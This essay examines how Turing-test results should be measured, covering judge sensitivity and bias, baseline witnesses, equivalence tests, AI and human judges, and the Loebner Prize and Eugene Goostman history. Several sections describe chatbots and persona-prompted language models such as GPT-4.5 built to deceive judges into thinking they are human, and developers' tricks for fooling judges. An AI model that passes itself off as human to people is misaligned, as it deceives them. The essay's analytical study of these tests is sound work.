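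Judges who label 90% of humans and 90% of machines "human" have a d' of 0 and a c of −1.28. Judges who label 30% of each "human" also have a d' of 0, but their c is 0.52.

For a real example, Rathi and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the same transcripts that their student readers had judged, with the same instructions:

| | Student readers | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Hits (humans called human) | 73% | 92% |
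| False alarms (machines called human) | 47% | 75% |
| z(hits) | 0.613 | 1.405 |
| z(false alarms) | −0.075 | 0.674 |
| Sensitivity, d' | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Leaning, c | −0.27 | −1.04 |

GPT-4o judged 49% of the transcripts correctly and the students 60%. GPT-4o was less accurate because it called 81% of the witnesses human when almost two-thirds of them were machines. Measured by d', it separated humans from machines about as well as the students did, which doesn't support Rathi and colleagues' conclusion that GPT-4o is less sensitive than people to the difference.

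GPT-4o is still not a good judge. It lets three in four machines through, which makes it useless as a filter in its current form. The evaluator could address this by asking for a score instead of a verdict and setting a stricter threshold, but low sensitivity is much harder to fix.

In a three-party test, a judge may favour one side of the screen or whichever answer comes first. The same formulas work if the evaluator counts how often the judge picks the first answer when it is the right choice (hits) and when it is the wrong one (false alarms).

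Sensitivity can also be negative. A d' well below zero means that the judges noticed a difference between the human and the machine but mistook one for the other, as they did when GPT-4.5 was given a persona prompt.

### What a baseline witness can show

A baseline witness is a deliberately weak machine that competent judges should recognize as a machine. If judges mistake it for a human, they may have misunderstood the task or clicked at random, and their verdicts on a better machine are weak evidence of whether it matches humans.

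Jones and Bergen used ELIZA to check for weak judges in their three-party test. Students picked it as the human 18% of the time and Prolific workers 27%, both significantly below chance. The judges were evidently trying, and they could tell at least some machines from humans in this test.

But ELIZA is a very easy case. A teacher who gives a class one simple sum learns who can add, not who can do calculus. The readers in Rathi and colleagues' study show how far the same people's sensitivity can vary from one machine to another. These d' values follow from the published pass rates, with 73% for humans as the hit rate:

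| Machine witness | Pass rate with readers | d' |
|---|---|---|
| ELIZA | 12% | 1.79 |
| GPT-4o, told only to seem human | 30% | 1.14 |
| GPT-4o, told to be sarcastic and moody | 64% | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o, told to write informally with mistakes | 84% | −0.38 |

The judges' sensitivity fell steadily as the prompts improved, and by the end they were wrong more often than right. An evaluator who used only ELIZA and the last version of GPT-4o would miss this decline. They would see the judges pass the check and then fail to catch the machine, and might wrongly conclude that good judges had met a machine that matched humans. Several baselines of increasing difficulty are therefore much better than one. A current model with a plain prompt is a sensible addition, because it writes fluently but does little to disguise that it is a machine.

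*Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, by Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, reports a case of the same problem. The researchers asked people whether a pattern of eye movements over a picture came from a human or a machine, and included some trials as checks. When the fake pattern was a single random point repeated, people caught it 82% of the time. When the researchers laid the same eye movements over different pictures, people were right only 50% of the time. Reporting only the 82% would have made these judges look competent at a task they could hardly do.

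Jones and Bergen also used ELIZA as a baseline. With the plain prompt, neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 did significantly better than ELIZA in either pool. Both are far more capable than ELIZA, so a low win rate is a poor measure of how advanced a machine is.

### Why "no different from chance" is easy to achieve

In the Finnish test, 17 final verdicts were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Segersven and Henttonen's preregistered criterion was that the model would pass if the judges' accuracy did not differ significantly from chance. Their accuracy did not differ significantly (p = 0.865), so the model passed.

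Excluding undecided verdicts, the judges were right 17 times out of 33 (52%), with a 95% confidence interval of about 35% to 67%. This result is compatible with guessing, but also with being able to spot the machine almost two-thirds of the time.

With 33 verdicts, at least 23 (70%) have to be right before the result counts as better than chance. If the judges could identify the machine 65% of the time, they would reach 23 in only about one experiment in three, and the machine would pass in the rest. A researcher could make a pass more likely by recruiting fewer judges.

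Segersven and Henttonen had no such motive, because they predicted that the model would fail. They also had more precise data than the final verdicts. Judges assessed 178 individual pairs of replies, and the judges' average identification ratios on these give a 95% interval of about −0.21 to 0.15, compared with −0.30 to 0.36 for the final verdicts. The judges were therefore probably not much good at the task. But some of them used clues that worked while others were misled by slang, so a result near zero doesn't mean that the replies were indistinguishable.

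Jones and Bergen acknowledge the same difficulty, writing that testing whether judges can distinguish a machine from a human "involves confirming the null hypothesis", which ordinary significance tests aren't designed to do. Among the Prolific workers, GPT-4.5 without a persona won 32 of 76 games (42%), which was not significantly below chance (p = 0.09), so by that test alone it was indistinguishable from a human. The same win rate over about 110 games would have been significantly below chance, and GPT-4.5 would have failed.

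They also tested whether each machine won significantly more than half its games. This avoids the problem, because more games make a real advantage easier to detect but don't help a machine that has none. But a machine that wins 73% of its games is still distinguishable from humans.

The remedy is an equivalence test, which medical researchers use to show that a cheap drug works as well as an expensive one. Before the experiment, the evaluator chooses a margin around 50% accuracy that is small enough not to matter. If the margin is 10 points, the machine counts as matching humans only if the whole confidence interval for judge accuracy falls between 40% and 60%. By convention this is a 90% interval, because the evaluator is running two tests at the 5% level, one at each end of the range.

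Under this rule, a small experiment produces a wide interval and the machine fails. The burden of proof has moved to the person who claims that there is no difference. If the judges really are guessing and each verdict is independent, an evaluator who wants an 80% chance of showing it needs roughly this many verdicts:

| Margin | Range for judge accuracy | Verdicts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 35% to 65% | 95 |
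| 10 points | 40% to 60% | 215 |
| 5 points | 45% to 55% | 860 |

The 90% interval for the Finnish final verdicts is about 38% to 65%. These verdicts could support a claim of equivalence only with a margin of just over 15 points, which would treat judges who are right almost two times in three as unable to tell the machine from a human. LLaMA with its persona prompt won 139 of 247 games in San Diego, which gives an interval of about 51% to 61%. It would narrowly fail an equivalence test with a margin of 10 points because judges picked it as the human too often.

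The right margin depends on the purpose of the test, and no formula gives it. Someone worried about fraud might accept a wide margin, since a chatbot that people catch 60% of the time still fools them 40% of the time. The claim that nobody can tell the machine from a human needs a narrower one. The evaluator has to publish the margin beforehand, because anyone who has seen the interval can choose a margin wide enough to contain it.

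Even a successful equivalence test applies only to the judges who took part. Testing a thousand careless judges would show very precisely that careless judges can't tell the machine from a human, but more careful judges might still be able to.

### Absent or missed

Zhao and colleagues designed their study to find out whether the text contains no difference between the human's writing and the machine's, or whether judges miss a difference that is there. A better judge might find a missed difference, but no judge could do better than chance if there were none.

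The researchers took their texts from the Strange Stories test, which uses short stories about things like lying, irony and misunderstanding. Each story ends with a question about what a character is thinking or doing, which people answer in their own words. The researchers collected answers from people and from two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-5. They kept only the answers that graders would mark as fully correct, so that nobody could spot the machine by its mistakes. They paired each machine answer with a human answer to the same story, which gave 119 pairs for GPT-4 and 120 for GPT-5.

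The judges were 3,824 native English speakers from Prolific. Each read one story and one pair of answers, gave one verdict, rated their confidence and explained their decision. Half had to say which answer came from a human, and the other half had to say which came from an AI. Every pair appeared in both orders and with both questions, and four people judged each combination.

Each person gave only one verdict. This is expensive, but it meant that nobody got tired or learned from earlier pairs, and a few unusual judges couldn't dominate the result. It also meant that the researchers couldn't tell which individuals were good at judging.

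The two models also took the test as judges, each on answers from its own generation:

| Judge and question | d' on GPT-4 text | d' on GPT-5 text |
|---|---|---|
| People, "Which is the AI?" | 1.36 | 0.77 |
| People, "Which is the human?" | 1.10 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4, "Which is the AI?" | 0.79 | not tested |
| GPT-4, "Which is the human?" | −1.11 | not tested |
| GPT-5, "Which is the AI?" | not tested | 2.09 |
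| GPT-5, "Which is the human?" | not tested | 2.01 |

A judge with no leaning gets roughly 65% of pairs right at a d' of 0.77 and 55% at 0.27. (These values aren't directly comparable with the two-party ones above, because a judge with two texts has more to go on. Textbooks often divide a paired d' by the square root of 2 to allow for this, and Zhao and colleagues did not.)

People still did better than chance with GPT-5, but only just when they had to find the human. It is odd that the question made such a difference, because each pair had one human answer and one AI answer, so finding either one identifies the other. Perhaps people look for signs of whichever one they are asked about, and have a clearer idea of what AI text looks like. Three-party tests usually ask which witness is the human, and this result suggests that the same judges might do better if asked which is the AI.

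To measure the difference in the text itself, Zhao and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier on how the two answers in each pair differed in 12 features, such as length, typos, punctuation and repetition. Training set the weight of each feature, and the classifier had no information about the stories. It identified the right source for 98.3% of the GPT-4 pairs and 92.5% of the GPT-5 pairs.

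GPT-5's answers were therefore somewhat closer to human ones, but a clear difference remained, and most people missed it. If the evaluator had used only the human verdicts on "Which is the human?", GPT-5 would have looked nearly indistinguishable from a person.

The comparison with the classifier is a little unfair to the people, because the classifier learned from labelled pairs, while each person saw one pair and got no training. But GPT-5 had no labelled pairs either, and its d' of about 2 means it got at least 84% right. GPT-5 may have had an advantage in recognising its own style, though GPT-4 got no such benefit.

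An evaluator can use a classifier that distinguishes the machine from humans to prove that judges missed a real difference. But a classifier's failure doesn't prove that there was no difference, because it may have used the wrong features, as a human judge might.

#### The outdated clue

Zhao and colleagues also worked out which features people relied on by training a second set of classifiers to predict people's verdicts. GPT-4's answers were noticeably longer than human ones, and people correctly treated length as a sign of AI. By GPT-5, most of the difference in length was gone. GPT-5 used more punctuation and made fewer typos than humans did, and these were now the best clues, but people made little use of them and still gave considerable weight to length.

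Human performance thus probably declined between the two models because the difference between machine and human became smaller and people kept looking for the old difference. The Finnish judges who trusted slang seem to have had the same trouble.

Zhao and colleagues compared people who used chatbots at least a few times a week with people who used them less. The frequent users did better only when the text came from GPT-5 and the question was which answer came from the AI. In that condition, they stopped relying on length and paid attention to punctuation and typos instead.

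When GPT-4 acted as judge, it tended to pick the longer answer, whether it was asked which text came from an AI or which came from a human. As a result, its d' was positive on one question and strongly negative on the other. It also had a heavy bias towards whichever answer came first.

GPT-5 used the right features almost perfectly but explained its verdicts badly. It reported treating detail, readability and an analytical tone as signs of AI, but in its verdicts it treated all three as signs of a human. People's explanations matched their choices better than GPT-5's matched its own. Evaluators who want to know what gave a machine away shouldn't rely on a machine judge's explanation.

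#### Written answers are not a conversation

The texts in the study were answers to a comprehension exercise, so nobody could ask a follow-up question as they could in a conversational test. The models were also not told to imitate a person. A persona prompt could remove the clues that exposed GPT-5, as the San Diego prompt did with punctuation. The classifier's 92.5% therefore does not show how well anyone could detect a model imitating a person in a chat, although the same method would work on chat transcripts.

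Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test with conversations. Human judges who read whole conversations recognised 66% of the human contributions and 47% of the machine ones. A simple classifier that saw one sentence at a time recognised 65% of the human contributions and 67% of the machine ones. So the sentences contained a difference that people missed, at least for the chatbots in the study, most of which were much older than GPT-5.

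The classifier did worse with chatbots that weren't in its training data, scoring slightly below the human judges. Its advantage also depended on having many examples. When Zhang and colleagues gave it only as many examples as people had received in a training session, it did about as well as they did on conversations.

### Machines as a second panel

Using another AI system as the judge is quicker than building a classifier, and the system can read the same transcripts the human judges saw. If it succeeds where they failed, the human judges were weak. Results from experiments with AI judges have varied widely.

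*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable results. It gave a range of AI systems both conversations from each of 557 games from Jones and Bergen's three-party test and asked them to identify the one with the human witness. The best language model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was right 77.9% of the time, compared with 54.6% for the original interrogators in the same games.

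The averages conceal a large gap between witnesses with and without the persona prompt:

| Judge | All games | Machines without persona | Machines with persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original interrogators | 54.6% | 68.5% | 39.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% | 93.4% | 57.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.9% | 95.8% | 59.0% |

Both models identified ELIZA as a machine every time, but did only modestly better than chance when the witness had a persona. The persona seems to fool machine judges much as it fools people, though not as badly.

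GPTZero, a commercial program for detecting AI-written text, was more accurate than any of the language models, at 89.4%. It looks for statistical patterns typical of language models, and the persona prompt made little difference to it. Its accuracy fell to 77.4% when it labeled each conversation separately instead of comparing two.

Yet GPTZero identified ELIZA only 59% of the time. ELIZA isn't a language model, and its sentences lack the patterns GPTZero looks for. An evaluator who used ELIZA as a baseline would have thrown out the best judge in the study. Failing a baseline can show that judges aren't paying attention, but it doesn't always mean they will fail on everything harder.

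GPTZero's success with the persona games shows that the San Diego transcripts contained a difference between the human and the machine, which the interrogators missed or misread. This weakens the claim that the machines were indistinguishable from humans, though not the claim that they could deceive those interrogators, who didn't have GPTZero to help them.

The best judges' results call for caution, though. Hager and colleagues point out that these judges were released after the witnesses, so their training data may have included text that those witnesses wrote. Jones and Bergen had also published their transcripts, so some judges may have been trained on the games themselves. Older language models did badly, with GPT-4 scoring 48% and GPT-3.5 scoring 40%.

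#### Three machines in 98

Researchers at Université Paris Cité got almost the opposite result. *When machines judge humanness* describes a live test in which seven language models, including GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, acted as interrogators. Each could ask one hidden witness up to ten questions before giving a verdict. In 238 tests, the models identified a machine only three times.

Qubit's *Az AI sem ismeri fel az AI-t a fordított Turing-teszten*, a Hungarian news report on the study, breaks down the results. Of the 238 tests, 140 had human witnesses, which leaves 98 with machines. The models correctly judged 123 of the 140 human witnesses to be human, but they detected a machine only three times. All three detections came in the 49 tests where the machine had only minimal instructions to act human. The models never detected a machine that had detailed instructions to adopt a personality,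 keep its answers short and make occasional typing errors.

The hit rate was therefore 88% and the false-alarm rate 97%. These rates give a d' of about −0.7 and a c of about −1.5, an even stronger leaning towards "human" than GPT-4o's. The negative d' means that the interrogators found the machines more convincing than the people, since leaning alone would have produced equal rates for both. On average, they gave machines a 0.88 probability of being human and gave the actual humans 0.78.

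Asking their own questions evidently didn't help the AI judges. According to Qubit, ChatGPT asked mostly about feelings, memories and relationships, Claude about thinking and reasoning, and Mistral about hobbies. Answer length didn't help either, because the witnesses with detailed instructions averaged 39 words per answer and the humans averaged 38.

#### Judging by ear

People have been better than machine judges at telling human speech from machine speech. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, recorded people talking to nine voice systems and to each other, and added some dialogues read from a script by a speech synthesiser. In an online game, 397 people listened and said whether one of the speakers was human or machine. They were right 72.8% of the time. Nine AI models that can process sound averaged 45.3%, and the best of them, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 62.8%.

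About two-thirds of the recordings in the test set came from machines or synthesisers, so a judge who always said "machine" would have scored 67% and beaten all nine models. Several of the models instead labelled most speakers human.

Here too, accuracy doesn't distinguish a judge's leaning towards one answer from its sensitivity, or ability to tell people from machines. OpenAI's GPT-4o audio model was right only 41% of the time overall. It recognised 96% of the humans and 27% of the voice systems, which gives a d' of about 1.2. Gemini recognised 58% of the humans and 73% of the voice systems, for a d' of about 0.8. GPT-4o therefore separated people from machines better on those recordings, despite its much lower accuracy. But it mistook more than 99% of the synthesised scripts for humans.

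People who said they were very familiar with AI were right 79% of the time, and the least familiar 64%. Familiarity helped more here than in most of the text experiments, possibly because voice systems still have obvious faults. Li and colleagues found that people could recognize these systems by their flat rhythm, weak emotion and excessive agreement.

Li and colleagues then trained one of the nine models to rate recordings on 18 features of human speech, such as rhythm and emotion, and to base its verdict on those ratings. Its accuracy rose from 42% to 96%, including 93% on the synthesised scripts, a kind of recording that wasn't in its training data. The untrained model had therefore failed to use plenty of information in the sound that could help tell humans from machines.

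#### Making sense of the conflict

The results conflict less than the headline figures suggest. Hager and colleagues gave their judges a pair of conversations, one of which had to involve a machine, so a judge couldn't call everyone human. The Paris interrogators and the speech models judged one case at a time, and many of them called nearly everyone human. Forcing a choice removes that bias, but it wouldn't have made the Paris models accurate, because their sensitivity was negative.

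The age difference between judges and witnesses probably explains much of the rest. The best judges in Hager and colleagues' study were about a year newer than the witnesses, while the Paris judges faced machines of their own generation. The persona prompt also matters. Against witnesses given one, the best language models in the study of paired conversations scored only 59%.

A fair comparison would use current models as both judges and witnesses, with and without a persona, and show each judge the same conversations singly and in pairs. Until somebody does that, an evaluator shouldn't treat a language model's failure to find a difference as evidence that there isn't one. Finding a difference is much more informative, if the evaluator has checked the model on conversations whose answers it can't have seen. The evaluator should also try a detector such as GPTZero and, if there are enough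 labelled transcripts, a classifier trained for the task, because each may catch a machine that the others miss.

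## Public milestones and systems built to beat the judges

Judges can miss a difference by accident, as most people did with GPT-5's punctuation. A developer who knows what judges look for can also hide the difference on purpose, and a famous test gives the developer a reason to. The argument runs as follows:

1. Passing a well-known test brings money or fame.
2. Whether a system passes depends on particular judges, who have particular habits and only a few minutes.
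3. Exploiting those habits costs less than building the ability that the test is supposed to show.
4. So developers who want to pass will put their effort into the judges.

A developer who tries ten versions of a chatbot and keeps the one people find most convincing is doing ordinary product testing, not cheating, but the resulting chatbot is fitted to those people. If this argument is right, an announcement that a machine has passed the test is weaker evidence about the machine than it appears.

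### The first Loebner contest

The Loebner Prize began at Boston's Computer Museum on 8 November 1991. Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, funded it, and a committee that included ELIZA's author, Joseph Weizenbaum, set the rules. The computer scientist Shieber, who served as a referee, describes the contest in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994).

The committee knew that no program of the time could pass as human in an open conversation, so it made the test easier. It found its ten judges through a newspaper job advertisement that asked for little beyond typing ability, and chose people with "no special expertise in computer science". Each witness had a single topic, which the developers chose for their own programs, and the judges had to stick to it. They also had to talk naturally, without "trickery or guile". In a conversation about Washington, a judge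 could have asked "Are there any zoos in Washington?" but not "Is Washington bigger than a breadbasket?"

Joseph Weintraub entered a program whose topic was "whimsical conversation". It worked much like ELIZA, repeating the judge's words with the pronouns changed, sometimes wrongly. Five of the ten judges took it for a human. The other five programs together fooled judges in only three of 50 verdicts.

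Weintraub had found a loophole, because whimsy is a style of talking and not a topic. A program that is supposed to discuss burgundy wines fails if it gives a nonsensical reply, but nonsense from Weintraub's program passed as whimsy. Shieber compares this with PARRY, whose evasions looked like symptoms of paranoia. After the contest, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have unmasked his own program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see if the program repeated it later, or asking the same question several times, but the rules forbade both.

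The winner's prize was only $1,500, but the contest drew plenty of publicity. One newspaper headline read "Computer fools half of human panel", though the judges had, on average, ranked both human witnesses above every program. Weintraub took out an advertisement that called his program the "first to pass the Turing Test", but dropped it after the committee threatened to sue.

The count was also slightly unfair to the judges. They knew that at least two witnesses were human, and technical problems had left exactly two. A judge who mistook one of the humans for a machine therefore had to call a machine human to reach two. Three judges mistook one of the humans for a computer, at least one of them because that witness knew too much about Shakespeare. Robert Epstein, who organized the contest, replied that the rule could have forced at most two such errors.

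Organizers have an interest in the result as well. In 1991 they cut each conversation from about fifteen minutes to about seven, partly because of technical problems and partly to meet the press's deadlines. The third contest had eight judges from the media, who could also report on the contest they had judged. One of them, an editor, described the experience in Education Week's *You Be The Judge* (1993).

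### What entrants learned about the judges

Hutchens (1996), a later winner, explained his methods in detail in *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating*. The paper also lists some ways earlier entrants had limited what judges could ask. One program posed as a young child. Another typed so slowly that a judge had time for only one or two questions. Thomas Whalen, who won in 1994, invented a barely literate cleaner who worked nights, so that the character would know nothing about books, newspapers or prime-time television. Judges could watch each message appear as the witness typed it, so Hutchens added pauses and typing errors.

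Hutchens gave himself one month, February 1996, to build a program that could win. He wanted a win to show that something was wrong with the contest. He started with the transcripts of all the earlier contests and noticed that the most common sign of a program was word-for-word repetition. Longer replies seemed more human than curt ones. Most of the judges' questions began with a word such as "what" or "where", which made it easy to reuse the rest of the question in a stock reply. For example, "What is a glooble?" would become "I don't know what a glooble is".

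Hutchens's program, HeX, first looked for a prepared answer. If it found none, it checked whether the judge was trying a common trick, such as a sum or a nonsense word, for which Hutchens had written witty replies. If that also failed, it tried to generate its own sentence, using a program he had trained on text that included old contest transcripts.

HeX won. Weintraub had spent five years on his program, so the win is strong, direct evidence that studying the judges took little effort. The comparison is easy to win, though, because in 1996 no amount of effort could have produced a program that understood open conversation, and any trick that worked took less effort than that.

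Wilcox (2014), in *Winning the Loebner's*, says that the typical entrant had been working on a chatbot for more than five years. He and his wife won twice, with around 16,000 rules each time. Many of the rules answered remarks that few people would ever make, because a user who gets an exact reply to an unusual remark feels understood. Cleverbot, a rival with over 50 million recorded lines of chat, had not qualified for the final since 2010. Wilcox's skill as a writer clearly mattered a lot, but he openly says that the job was to create the "illusion" of a partner who understands.

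Developers also tailored their programs to the qualifying round, which involved no conversation. In one type of question, programs had to say whether Mary or Jim was shorter, given the relative heights of Tom, Mary and Jim. Wilcox could handle this type with three rules, and his programs had almost always qualified in first place. In 2013 the organizers switched without warning to questions that might come up in a chat. Wilcox had entered an unfinished program in a shell designed for the usual questions, and it took the fourth and last qualifying place.

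### When the judges changed

In 1995 the organizers dropped the restricted topics and let judges ask trick questions. The judges that year all worked in the computer industry, most of them as journalists. Hutchens reports that the programs did considerably worse than before. This supports the claim that success had depended on the judges and the rules, but the organizers changed both at once, so nobody can separate the two effects.

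Whalen's program, the winner in 1994, came second to Weintraub's in 1995. Whalen noticed that judges disliked hearing "I don't know" but tolerated replies that had nothing to do with the question. He thought he lost because he refused to use such replies. So a contest can reward catering to the judges even when some developers have other aims. Developers who refuse to do it lose, and the others can see why by reading the transcripts.

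A single weak judge could also change the result. Wilcox fooled one judge in his five years of finals, in 2010. He attributes this to a "foolish judge", to a human witness who was trying to seem like a machine, and to his program's code for emotions. He had a harder time in 2013, when all four judges were professors. He complains that some of them asked unusual questions and misspelled words on purpose. The rules allowed this, and from an evaluator's point of view it was what the judges should have done.

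### Shieber's criticism and Loebner's reply

Shieber didn't think better rules would fix the contest. He argued that a technology prize works when it has a clear purpose and the task is just beyond what engineers can already do. His example was a prize for human-powered flight that the engineer Henry Kremer established in 1959. The science of flight was well understood by then, and a team won the prize in 1977 by solving the remaining engineering problems.

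He then imagined a similar prize in 1492, awarded each year for the highest human-powered flight. A clever man wins the first contest with big springs on his shoes. The next contest is only a year away, too soon to invent the wing, so everyone builds bigger springs. Twenty-five years later, the head of the committee announces that human-powered flight has made little progress. Epstein had made a very similar remark about the 25 years since ELIZA after the 1991 contest.

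Loebner answered that the yearly prize gave people time for long-term projects, because there would always be another contest to enter, and that weak winners would encourage stronger rivals. He argued that even research on springs might have been useful, since eighteenth-century coaches had terrible suspension. Hutchens quotes his hope that the contest would "serve as a tool to measure the state of the art". In a letter to the magazine Salon, Loebner (2003) asked how the contest still differed from Turing's exercise, now that the "horrible rule" restricting conversation had gone.

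That was a fair question, and by then the format did look a lot like Turing's. But Shieber's main complaint was about giving a prize every year to the best of a weak field, and events mostly supported him. Loebner's contest had ranked a program written in a month above one that took five years. Salon (2003) described academics as "loudly boycotting" the contest. It offered $25,000 for passing a limited Turing test and $100,000 for passing a full one, and nobody had won either prize by the time it ended in 2019. The language models that later fooled most of their judges came from research unrelated to the contest.

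### Eugene Goostman

On 7 June 2014, the University of Reading held a Turing test contest at the Royal Society in London. The winner was Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that three programmers first built in Saint Petersburg in 2001. Its persona is a boy of 13 from the Ukrainian city of Odesa, whose father is a gynaecologist and who keeps a guinea pig.

The character excuses most of the mistakes a chatbot makes, because a boy of that age needn't know much and someone writing in a foreign language may easily misunderstand a question. The idea was already in use in 1997, when, according to *Human-Computer Conversation*, a program that claimed to be a 14-year-old girl marooned on a desert island narrowly lost the Loebner Prize.

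The 30 judges included a professor of artificial intelligence, an actor from the science-fiction comedy *Red Dwarf* and a member of the House of Lords who had campaigned for Turing's pardon. Each had five-minute chats, and ten took Goostman for a real person, according to Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test*.

Ten out of 30 is 33%, just over the 30% mark that the organizers had taken from Turing's forecast. With so few judges, one vote is worth more than three points. The intervals below show how little such contests can establish about a program:

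| Contest | Program | Judges fooled | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loebner Prize, 1991 | Weintraub's program | 5 of 10 | 50% | 24% to 76% |
| Loebner Prize, 2008 | Elbot | 3 of 12 | 25% | 9% to 53% |
| Loebner Prize, 2008 | Eugene Goostman | 1 of 12 | 8% | 1% to 35% |
| Royal Society, 2014 | Eugene Goostman | 10 of 30 | 33% | 19% to 51% |

If Goostman's true rate of fooling judges had been 25%, it would still have fooled at least ten of 30 judges about one time in five. It had come close to the 30% threshold before, with 29% at a contest in 2012. Elbot would have passed the threshold in 2008, six years earlier than Goostman, if it had fooled one more judge. Weintraub's program had easily passed it in 1991, so Goostman wasn't the first, even by the organizers' own standard.

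*Passing the Turing Test Does Not Mean the End of Humanity*, a paper by the organizers, says the judges knew that one of their two hidden partners was a human and the other a machine. A judge guessing at random would therefore have been wrong 50% of the time, well above the 30% mark. Goostman fooled 33% of the judges, so they were if anything better than chance at identifying it, although the interval for that rate just reaches 50%.

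Kevin Warwick, who organized the event, expected people to object that other programs had already passed. He replied that this contest was independently verified, left conversations unrestricted and had more simultaneous comparisons than any before it. The lack of restrictions answers the main objection to the 1991 contest. But a character who is 13 and struggles with English limits a conversation about as well as a topic rule does, except that the developer imposes the limit instead of the organizer.

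Critics made the same point. The NESS (2014), a sceptics' site, said the persona had lowered the bar. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson published his own chat with Goostman, in which he asked whether a shoebox or Mount Everest was bigger. Goostman said it couldn't choose right now and asked where he was from. When he asked how many legs a camel has, it answered "Something between 2 and 4", and it later gave the same answer for an ant.

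In Aaronson's transcript, one simple question was enough to expose Goostman. Aaronson already knew that he was talking to a chatbot, so the transcript doesn't show what he would have decided as a judge. The natural comparison for Goostman is a real 13-year-old from Odesa writing in English, who might make grammar mistakes but would know that Mount Everest is bigger than a shoebox.

The judges at the Royal Society were also free to ask about shoeboxes, but in one of the organizers' transcripts, the judge opened with small talk. The hidden partner told the judge to "use better grammar", and the judge apologized. The partner's message was about 150 characters long and arrived 13 seconds after the judge's last one. Hardly anyone types that fast, so the partner was probably one of the five programs in the contest.

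### Persona prompts

Jones and Bergen's prompt for GPT-4.5 describes an older and much less exotic character than Goostman, but it offers some of the same protection. The introverted 19-year-old doesn't try very hard to seem human and has no "expansive world knowledge", so answering a difficult question with "idk" would be in character.

The rest of the prompt gave the model information that a human participant would already have had, such as recent news, the local time and what the study paid. Jones and Bergen gave the same kind of background to the models without a persona. The persona added a character and a way of writing, and with these GPT-4.5's win rate rose from 36% to 73%.

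OpenAI must have spent far more on GPT-4.5 than anyone spent on the prompt, yet the model clearly failed without a persona, losing almost two-thirds of its games, and clearly passed with a page of instructions. In this respect the incentive argument has changed since the 1990s. Hutchens had to use tricks because he had no machine that could hold a conversation, while Jones and Bergen could add their instructions to a model that already could.

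They reject the charge that the models passed only through "cheap tricks." In a three-party game, the machine has to seem more human than a real person, so superficial tricks alone can't make it win, although superficial faults can make it lose.

The answer is partly right. GPT-4.5 also had to make sense for five minutes, which ELIZA couldn't have done in any style. But real people can lose for superficial reasons too, such as punctuating carefully when the judge takes good punctuation as a sign of AI.

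Another objection is that the credit belongs to whoever wrote the prompt. Jones and Bergen call this "a distinction without a difference", since ELIZA's success also depended on its programmers, and a developer could train a model to behave the same way without the prompt. They are right if the concern is fraud, because a fraudster can write a prompt too. The distinction matters more if the claim is that the model itself knows how to seem human. Bergen told UC San Diego that the models could appear human but were perhaps less able "to figure out what it would take". That may already be out of date, since ChatGPT 5.2 wrote its own persona prompt in the Finnish test and the judges did no better than chance.

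### Choosing the best of 35

Jones and Bergen chose the persona prompt and their two main models after an exploratory study with users of the public website turingtest.live. They had tried five prompts and seven language models, which make 35 possible combinations. A developer who picks the best of 35 versions may get one that suits the judges or one that was just lucky.

To see how much luck can do, suppose that all 35 versions have a true win rate of 45%, and that the developer tries each one in 50 games. The scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of

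√(0.45 × 0.55 / 50) ≈ 0.07, or 7 percentage points

The highest of 35 such scores will be about 2.1 standard deviations above the true rate, on average:

45% + 2.1 × 7 ≈ 60%

So the developer can expect a best score of about 60%, even though all the versions are equally good and would lose more games than they win in the long run. The developer can correct for this by testing the chosen version in new games. In 500 of them, it would probably score close to 45%.

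The same thing can happen in a public contest. Goostman was one of five programs at the Royal Society, and only the winner made the news. If each program had a true 25% chance of fooling a judge and the verdicts were independent, the chance that at least one program would fool ten or more of the 30 judges would have been about two in three.

Testing the chosen version in new games doesn't help if the new judges share the beliefs that earned it a high score. Suppose one version uses slang, and most visitors to the website believe chatbots never do. It will score high with them and equally high with a fresh sample of people who share that belief. The score will fall only when the developer finds judges with different beliefs, such as people who have often seen chatbots use slang.

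Jones and Bergen's main study used new games with students and Prolific workers, so a lucky exploratory score can't explain the 73% or the persona's advantage over the plain prompt. But the website's users, the students and the Prolific workers probably had similar ideas in early 2025 about how a chatbot writes. The study therefore doesn't show how well the prompt would have worked on people with other ideas, perhaps retired teachers or professional editors. Finding out would require testing different kinds of judges rather than more students.

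### Would a large laboratory do this?

Hobbyists and academics built nearly all of these systems. Shieber described the Loebner entrants as amateurs "almost without exception", and Jones and Bergen are cognitive scientists who wanted to know whether a model could pass. But Weintraub sold his program commercially, and Wilcox advertised his services in his article about winning. The sums involved were small, and the history of the Loebner Prize isn't much of a guide to what OpenAI or Google would do.

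There is little evidence that large laboratories tune their models for imitation tests, and the scores without a persona suggest that they don't. Without one, GPT-4o won 21% of its games, about as many as ELIZA, although its prompt explicitly told it to convince the interrogator that it was human. A model trained for this test would presumably have done better. This evidence is only indirect, because training a model to play characters, for games or companionship, would make it better at following a persona prompt but might not improve its score without one.

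Professionals respond to the incentive too. Shieber mentions the Message Understanding Conferences, where research groups tested their language systems on a narrow task with funding from the American defence research agency DARPA. Over several years the entrants moved towards less sophisticated methods, such as spotting key words and filling in templates, because those did better on the task. Although they had no judges to impress, they too concentrated on the test and neglected the ability it was meant to measure.

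A large company has fairly little to gain from a Turing test, since few customers want an assistant that pretends to be a 19-year-old. A high place in a ranking based on preference votes is worth much more to it, so the incentive argument applies more strongly to those rankings.

### Announcing a pass

The University of Reading, which had run the contest, announced in *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) that a "computer programme" had passed the test "for the very first time". A day later, the science news site Phys.org published *First Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014), which called the program a "supercomputer". New Electronics' *Supercomputer passes Turing Test for the first time* repeated the word and presented winning more than 30% of rounds as a settled rule for passing.

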